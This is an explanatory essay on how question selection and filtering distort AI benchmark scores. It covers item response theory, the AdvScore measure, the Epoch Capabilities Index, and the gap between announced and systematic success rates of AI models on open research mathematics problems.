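Many leaderboards make a similar assumption without stating it. Truong and colleagues prove that if a model's average score contains all the information about its ability, then one number describes that ability and every item has the same slope. The proof assumes that answers to different items are independent once ability is known.

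A computer program fits abilities and difficulties together from a table of results, but a small example can be worked by hand. Suppose all items within a test are equally hard, every slope is 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Y | 73% | not taken | 1 |
| Z | not taken | 50% | 3 |

X's score on the easy test gives it an ability of 2. X scored 27% on the hard test, which puts that test's difficulty one unit above X's ability, at 3. Z scored 50% on the hard test, so its ability is 3. That is two units above Y's ability, although Y took a different test and got a higher score. The formula predicts that Z would score 95% on the easy test.

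This comparison depends entirely on X, so it can mislead if X was the model used to filter the hard test. Suppose filtering lowered X's score on that test from 27% to 5%. The calculation would then overestimate both the hard test's difficulty and Z's ability, putting each at 4.9 instead of 3. Models that took only the filtered test would look much better than they are. The link between tests should therefore come from models that played no part in the filtering.

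Item response theory can also correct for questions that had no chance of inclusion. If several models answered the rejected questions, their results give an estimate of each question's difficulty, which the formula can use to predict how a new model would do. Unlike inverse-probability weighting, this method requires that questions hard for the old models are also hard for the new one.

### Whether an item is hard only for models

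A low score on an adversarial test may mean that the questions exploit a weakness of AI, or just that they are hard or badly written. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, use human answers to tell these apart. They fit the formula above to people and models together, and calculate each question's AdvScore:

AdvScore = μ/(1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The margin μ is the predicted success rate of a skilled person minus that of a skilled model, where "skilled" means above their group's average. The penalty δ measures disagreement among the best human participants, which suggests that a question is ambiguous. The bonus κ is larger for questions that separate strong test-takers from weak ones. A positive average means that a dataset is harder for models than for people.

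Sung and colleagues compared four datasets of adversarial questions, using ten models released up to 2024. Their own dataset, AdvQA, scored 0.31, and TrickMe, an older set of trivia questions, scored 0.13. The other two had negative scores, meaning they were easier for the models than for people. FM2, a set of claims to check, scored −0.07, and Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions, scored −0.21. Both had been negative since 2022, although people still called them adversarial.

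The comparison favours AdvQA because its writers earned rewards for questions with a high AdvScore. Part of the gap may also reflect who took the test, since some of AdvQA's human answers came from teams at a live quiz competition, while Bamboogle's came from crowdworkers.

A more basic weakness of AdvScore is that its formula gives each question a single difficulty for both people and models. If a dataset's skilled people have higher estimated ability than its skilled models, every question with a positive slope gets a positive margin, even if the models answered it better. AdvScore can therefore show whether people or models do better on a dataset overall, but it is a poor guide to which questions are hard only for models. Comparing the two groups' actual success rates on each question would identify those questions more directly.

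### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known use of these methods for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the logistic formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items, because item results are often unavailable. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now covers 41 benchmarks.

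Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. Interpreting a benchmark score depends heavily on the benchmark's slope, which is how quickly scores rise with ECI. ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) have the same difficulty, but going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

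Scores near either end of a benchmark's scale measure ability imprecisely. In a simple calculation from *A benchmark is a sensor*, one benchmark score gives a hypothetical model an estimated ability of 161.6 ± 0.75, but a score of 95% gives an estimate of 176 ± 4. Estimates are also imprecise near the bottom of the scale, where scores on many filtered tests start out. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score close to zero on them.

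The table of results is also a selected sample, because developers choose which scores to publish. Epoch AI tries to reduce this bias by running its own tests and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report scores whether they are good or bad. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives it about twice the influence, even though the questions and answers are the same.

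Analysing individual tasks would avoid that last problem. *Messier* (2026), a collection of detailed results from AI agents, fits the equal-slope version of the formula to results on individual tasks. Its ranking of 74 models broadly agrees with the ECI's, which suggests that using benchmark averages has little effect on the overall ranking.

A more serious difficulty is that ability has more than one dimension. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 one of 164, but on software engineering alone Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. The overall scores also change as new results come in. By late October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166, so a two-point gap is a weak basis for choosing between models.

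The mismatch is larger between people and models. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI but are close to guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can fit both. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore gives each test-taker four abilities, which predict left-out scores much better than a single ability does.

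Estimating the extra abilities requires more data than anyone has. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to assume, for example, that new versions of a model tend to be better than old ones. Even then, four out of ten runs placed the human groups differently.

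Readers also can't tell from an ECI value what a model can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the ECI can combine many benchmarks but is harder to interpret than METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues could predict METR's horizons fairly well from their scores, but a high score doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) took the two models with the highest ECI and tested them on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Neither met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

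### What a benchmark builder must save

Most of these corrections are easy if the builder keeps the right records, and impossible if the records are gone. To let others correct a selected test, its builder should save:

- every candidate question, including abandoned drafts, with a label that connects the different versions of one question
- the selection rule and each question's inclusion probability, along with the reason for every rejection by a human reviewer
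- each filter model's answer to every candidate, with the model's exact version, settings and number of tries
- every later model's result on each question, with separate codes for a wrong answer, a refusal, a technical error and a question it never received
- human answers to the same questions, with some measure of each person's expertise
- every change to an answer key, with its date

Builders can share most of this without publishing the questions. The Stanford database of results on Phan and colleagues' exam identifies each question by an ID and withholds its text. It also shows why missing and wrong answers need separate codes. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0% there, compared with 16.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may only mean that the database holds very few of Flash's answers.

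Builders should also keep a small random sample of the rejected questions and have experts check the answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, a 1% sample of the rejected attempts would have been about 570 questions. If a model got 90% of those right, its accuracy on all the rejected attempts would be known to within about 2.5 points, and the range of 11% to 93% would shrink to a few points.

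## Research mathematics under four ways of choosing problems

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems taken from mathematicians' own research, for about $4 each. In August, a pre-release version of the model had solved only two of 68 well-known open problems, with a budget of $300 each. The model was nearly the same both times, so most of the difference must come from the problems and the test rules.

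In 2026, people could judge AI's ability in research mathematics from four kinds of evidence: successes that companies announced, questions from mathematicians' work, a list of hard problems picked by an expert, and a list ranked by a fixed rule. The success rates ranged from 3% to 90%.

### Announced successes

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems, found by an internal version of Astra. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it was given. If so, OpenAI tried at least 200 problems, and perhaps 1,000 or more.

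The cost of these successes is also unclear. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the total tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison took this to mean under $2,000 for each problem. Under either reading, the figure excludes money spent on problems the model failed to solve.

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, complained in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that "successes are announced and failures are not." According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, he also objected that companies often don't disclose what they spent, how much human experts guided the model, or how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that announcements rarely compare different models on the same problems.

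A few groups have published complete counts, mostly for the Erdős problems. These are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website. In January 2026, Google's Aletheia, a system built on Gemini, tried 700 problems that the site listed as open. Human reviewers found 13 useful results, of which four were apparently new solutions and nine were already in the literature. The success rate is 1.9% if both kinds count and 0.6% if only the new solutions do. A public database of AI attempts on Erdős problems gave a similar rate in early 2026, between 1% and 2%.

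Adamczewski and Bloom describe another complete run, in which Tsoukalas and colleagues gave an AI agent all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%. Those nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which the agent unambiguously resolved, so the success rate depends on what counts as a success even when the number of attempts is known.

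On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal frontier model. OpenAI also disclosed how many problems the model had tried, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives as about 4,000, so the model made progress on 9%. It fully solved about 234 of the 372 problems (63%), or 6% of those it tried, and solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

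Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. Its models are unlikely to have become five times worse, so the difference probably comes from which problems OpenAI posed and how much computation it used. Leech and colleagues also say that the October results used far less computation per problem than some earlier ones.

They estimate very roughly that each October result took $100 to $1,000 of computation. OpenAI tried about 17 problems for every one the model fully solved, so if the failed attempts cost about as much, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. The release's most striking result probably cost far more. It concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says where certain zeros of the zeta function lie, and it excluded a quarter of the strip where they could have been. OpenAI says this result didn't come from its standard procedure.

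Each of these successes is strong evidence about what the model could do, because nobody proves an open conjecture by lucky guessing. But the list of successes doesn't show how likely the model is to solve the next problem a mathematician brings to it. If that problem resembles the 4,000 that OpenAI tried, 6% is a much better guess than any based on the 234 solutions alone.

### Questions from mathematicians' own work

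First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI on questions that they have answered but not yet published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten such questions in *First Proof* (2026), from fields ranging from topology to numerical linear algebra, and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February. Each answer is a proof of about five pages or less, whereas the Berkeley meeting of 2025 required numerical answers.

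The project tried roughly 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI before choosing the ten. The published criteria don't require that a model fail a question, but the choice still depended partly on the models. The organisers rejected questions if a model found an existing answer they hadn't known about, which excludes some successes, or if the systems couldn't restate the question in their own words, which excludes some failures. They also tested extra questions to find the boundary between what the models could and couldn't solve, and what they learned may have affected the final choice. This selection is still much milder than in Humanity's Last Exam.

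Abouzaid and colleagues say that their questions come from "the true distribution of questions that mathematicians are currently working on". This is too strong, because they included only questions that somebody had solved with a short proof. Suppose a group of mathematicians works on 100 questions in a year, and a model then tries all of them:

| Questions | Number | Solved by the model | Success rate |
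|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians found a short proof | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Mathematicians found a long proof | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Mathematicians found no proof | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| All questions | 100 | 15 | 15% |

A test like First Proof would draw from the top row, and a list of open problems would draw from the third. The method of selection also fixes the human score on each, so neither score is a fair standard for judging a model. Mathematicians get 0% on any list of open problems and 100% on First Proof, because somebody had to solve each of its questions before it could be included.

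Most of the February questions were lemmas, which are intermediate steps in longer proofs. Mathematicians had already decided what the steps should be. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the last and best-defined stage of research.

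The February round had no formal grading scheme. The organisers gave the best public models one attempt at each question, and the models struggled with many of the questions. The organisers expected that some back-and-forth would have produced better answers.

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty experts graded the 39 answers without knowing who had written them, and each answer had two or three referees. The referees also judged novelty, exposition and citations, and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best system's score as "six or seven", probably because the score depends on how one counts proofs that needed revision.

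First Proof (2026) reports a third round, held in October, which allowed solutions of up to 12 pages. Five systems had 24 hours each and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems on its own, for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a program that calls Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine for $1,888. Both scores were two problems higher than in June, when ProofCouncil cost $3,200 and OpenAI's model cost $117.

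Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A score of seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, and nine out of ten with 56% to nearly 100%. But the problems were not easy for every system. One built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 cost about as much as ProofCouncil and solved none of them.

### A hand-picked list of hard problems

Bloom had long objected to using his website as a benchmark. Many of the problems AI had solved there were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known methods. So in August 2026 he went through the 652 problems still open and picked the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI turned his choices into FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 conjectures.

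A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, 72 hours and $300 of computation. It has no internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 and earlier. The pre-release version of Astra resolved two conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none.

Two successes against none is weak evidence that Astra was better. If two equally good models had resolved two conjectures between them, one model would have resolved both about half the time. But when Epoch AI ran Astra again on the same problems, Astra resolved one of the two conjectures in all five attempts and the other in all three, and each of those successes cost less than $300. So its two original successes were not lucky runs, and the other four models had failed on both conjectures.

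The score also depends on the budget. During the same run, Astra disproved a third conjecture, about a question on sums of whole numbers that Erdős first asked in 1931. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because the attempt cost $405, which was over the budget limit. The test software had underestimated the cost by using another model's lower prices. With a limit of $500, the score would have been at least 4%.

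In less systematic tests with larger budgets, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. It resolved two of these in only one of three attempts each, so some of its failures in the original run may have been bad luck. Most of the other failures were not bad luck, since Epoch AI tried 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures two to five times each and all 172 attempts failed.

These complete records show how misleading the cost of an announced success can be. The two successes in the benchmark run cost $218 and $247, but including the budget for the 66 failures raises the cost to about $10,000 per success, more than 40 times as much. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and resolved five conjectures, about $44,000 each, although some of that money went on solving the same conjectures again.

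The 3% probably understates Astra's mathematical ability on these problems, because a model can find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean. Some arguments rely on standard theorems that nobody has yet added to Lean's library, and the model would have to prove those first. In OpenAI's October release, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. If Astra could likewise formalise only 42% of the correct arguments it found, then it found them for about five of the 68 conjectures, a success rate of 7%.

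### Selection by survival

The problems on Bloom's list had also remained unsolved after earlier attempts by AI. By August 2026, people had been trying models on the problems on his website for months, and any that the models had solved could not go on a list of open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Bloom expected AI to solve the easy problems and leave a core of hard ones.

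Even if no test maker filters the problems, the success rate on a list of open problems can fall as models improve, because solved problems leave the list. Suppose a list has 1,000 open problems, and on each attempt a model has a 50% chance of solving any of 100 accessible ones and no chance of solving the other 900. In its first attempt at the whole list, it solves 50 problems, or 5%. In a second attempt at the remaining 950, it solves 25, or 2.6%. A better model, with an 80% chance on each accessible problem, then tries the remaining 925. Only 25 of those are accessible, so it solves 20, or 2.2%. On the original list it would have solved 80, or 8%.

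AI had already resolved some famous problems, as well as obscure ones, before Bloom made his list. He names three famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI's AI disproved in May. If he had made the list earlier, he would presumably have included all three. AI would then have resolved five of 71 problems by August, or 7%, although not all within the same budget.

Open problems have survived human attempts too, but this selection can favour a model. A problem may have stayed open because people overlooked a simple argument or because few tried to solve it, and a model that approaches it differently might solve it quickly. A new model has a similar advantage on questions selected because an older model failed them. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that everybody may have missed a small change to existing methods that would solve even a famously difficult problem.

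Other lists of open problems have the same feature. ProofAtlas's *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using language models to compare them in pairs. ProofAtlas classes all 500 entries in the 6 October edition as open, under review or on hold, because solved problems appear only in earlier editions. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's release of the same date included results on 90 of ProofAtlas's top 500. The current list shows almost no sign of these results.

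Problems that survive selection can also be impossible to solve. FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch AI benchmark, requires a model to construct a mathematical object that a program can check. Epoch AI estimates that no such object exists for 10% to 40% of the 50 problems. At the time of the comment on Understanding AI, models had solved three, which is 6% of all 50 but 7% to 10% of those estimated to have a solution. FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids this difficulty by accepting either a proof or a disproof.

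### A list ranked by mentions

A fixed rule can replace an expert's judgement of which problems matter. In early December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

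This is the best evidence of the four for a sudden change in mathematics as a whole. Nobody could hand-pick problems that AI had solved, and the same kind of count for earlier years provides a human baseline. The recent pace is 16 times the previous record, which is far too large to be a quirk of the ranking. The 100 problems are not a sample from a larger set, so the 32% figure has no sampling error as a statement about them.

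The 32% covers everything anyone achieved on these problems, including AI working alone and people working with heavy help from AI, so it isn't a success rate for any model. For instance, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with internal Claude models. There was no limit on money, attempts or human guidance. Companies also have more reason to work on famous problems than on obscure ones, so an equally difficult problem that few papers mention might have had a much lower chance.

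Solving a problem can push it up the list if its rank counts mentions in papers written after the solution. The safest rule would count only papers from before the six months began. Related problems are another difficulty, because one breakthrough can settle several of them. In OpenAI's October release, for example, the solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two other new results from the same release. Bloom avoided most of this difficulty by choosing problems that don't immediately imply one another, although seven of his concern the same kind of set.

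Counterexamples are a minority of the AI results in both the ranking and OpenAI's release, although critics might suspect otherwise because a counterexample can be easier to find than a general proof. djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. In OpenAI's release, they made up 78 of 372 results, or 21%. The two sets were chosen differently, so their close agreement makes it unlikely that either way of choosing problems produced the result.

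### The four side by side

| What was sampled | Who chose | Result | Date | Budget | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems tried by OpenAI | OpenAI | 234 of about 4,000 fully solved (6%) | October 2026 | Roughly $100 to $1,000 per result | The model can solve many open problems, but only a small share of those it tries |
| Research questions with a known short proof | Mathematicians | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best system | June 2026 | $3,200 for all ten | The best system could prove most short lemmas once people had stated them |
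| The same kind of question, with new problems | Mathematicians | 7 of 10 for Astra, 9 of 10 for the best system | October 2026 | $36 and $1,888 for all ten | The same, with a cheap model nearly matching an expensive system |
| Erdős problems that seemed hardest and most interesting | Bloom | 2 of 68 for the best model (3%) | August 2026 | $300 per problem | A model can occasionally settle an important problem alone on a small budget |
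| The most-mentioned open problems | A fixed rule | 32 of 100 | June to December 2026 | No limit | Mathematicians and AI together are resolving famous problems much faster than before |

How useful AI is to a mathematician depends on the problem. First Proof is the relevant test for someone who needs a five-page lemma, while someone who spends $300 on a famous conjecture will probably not get a solution. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 3% that AI hardly matters for research mathematics, or from the 90% that it can do nearly all of it.

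### Separating selection from progress

Much of the gap between 3% and 32% comes from the budget and from whose solutions count, rather than from the difference between Bloom's choices and a ranking by mentions, or between August and December. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* web page reports that people or AIs have solved 17 of the benchmark's problems since August. That is about a quarter of the list within a few months, compared with about a third of the most-mentioned problems in six months. When both figures count the same kind of solution, the hand-picked problems do not look much harder than the most-mentioned ones.

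The 17 solutions also make the 3% a poor guide to what AI could do by the end of the year. But they don't show how much the models had improved, because people may have spent far more than $300 on each problem and solved some of them without AI. To measure the improvement, Epoch AI would have to give newer models the same single attempt and $300 budget for each problem.

Astra's results are the clearest case of problem selection mattering more than progress. It solved 70% of the First Proof problems and 3% of the Erdős conjectures within about two months, and even the 7% estimate that allows for the difficulty of writing proofs in Lean is far below 70%. Most of the gap must come from differences between the problems, since mathematicians had already found a short proof for every First Proof question but there was no known proof for any of the Erdős conjectures.

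Changes over time are harder to interpret. Aletheia found new solutions to 0.6% of 700 problems in January, and OpenAI's model fully solved 6% of about 4,000 in October. The tenfold increase probably reflects real progress, especially since some of the easiest open problems had already been solved by then. But OpenAI's list covered most areas of mathematics, and nobody has run Aletheia on it, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

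The rise in First Proof scores from June to October is weaker evidence. ProofCouncil solved seven problems in June and nine in October, and OpenAI's model solved five and then seven, but the two rounds used different problems. If a system's true success rate were 70% in both rounds, it would solve at least two more problems in the second about a quarter of the time. The two systems' results also aren't independent, because ProofCouncil uses OpenAI's model and an easier set of problems would have helped both.

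Keeping the same problems removes that difficulty, but once somebody publishes a solution to one of the Erdős conjectures, later models may learn it in training. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping any conjecture resolved before a model's training ended and comparing all models on the rest. This would remove both of the conjectures that Astra resolved, so Astra's score would fall to zero. A new model that resolved two of the remaining conjectures would then seem to have made a breakthrough, even if it were no better than Astra.

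First Proof could avoid both difficulties by running the systems it has already tested on each new set of problems before publishing the solutions. The June run of OpenAI's model cost only $117. If that model also solved seven of the October problems, the rise from five to seven would be due to easier problems or luck. If it solved only two or three, Astra's seven would be much better evidence of progress.
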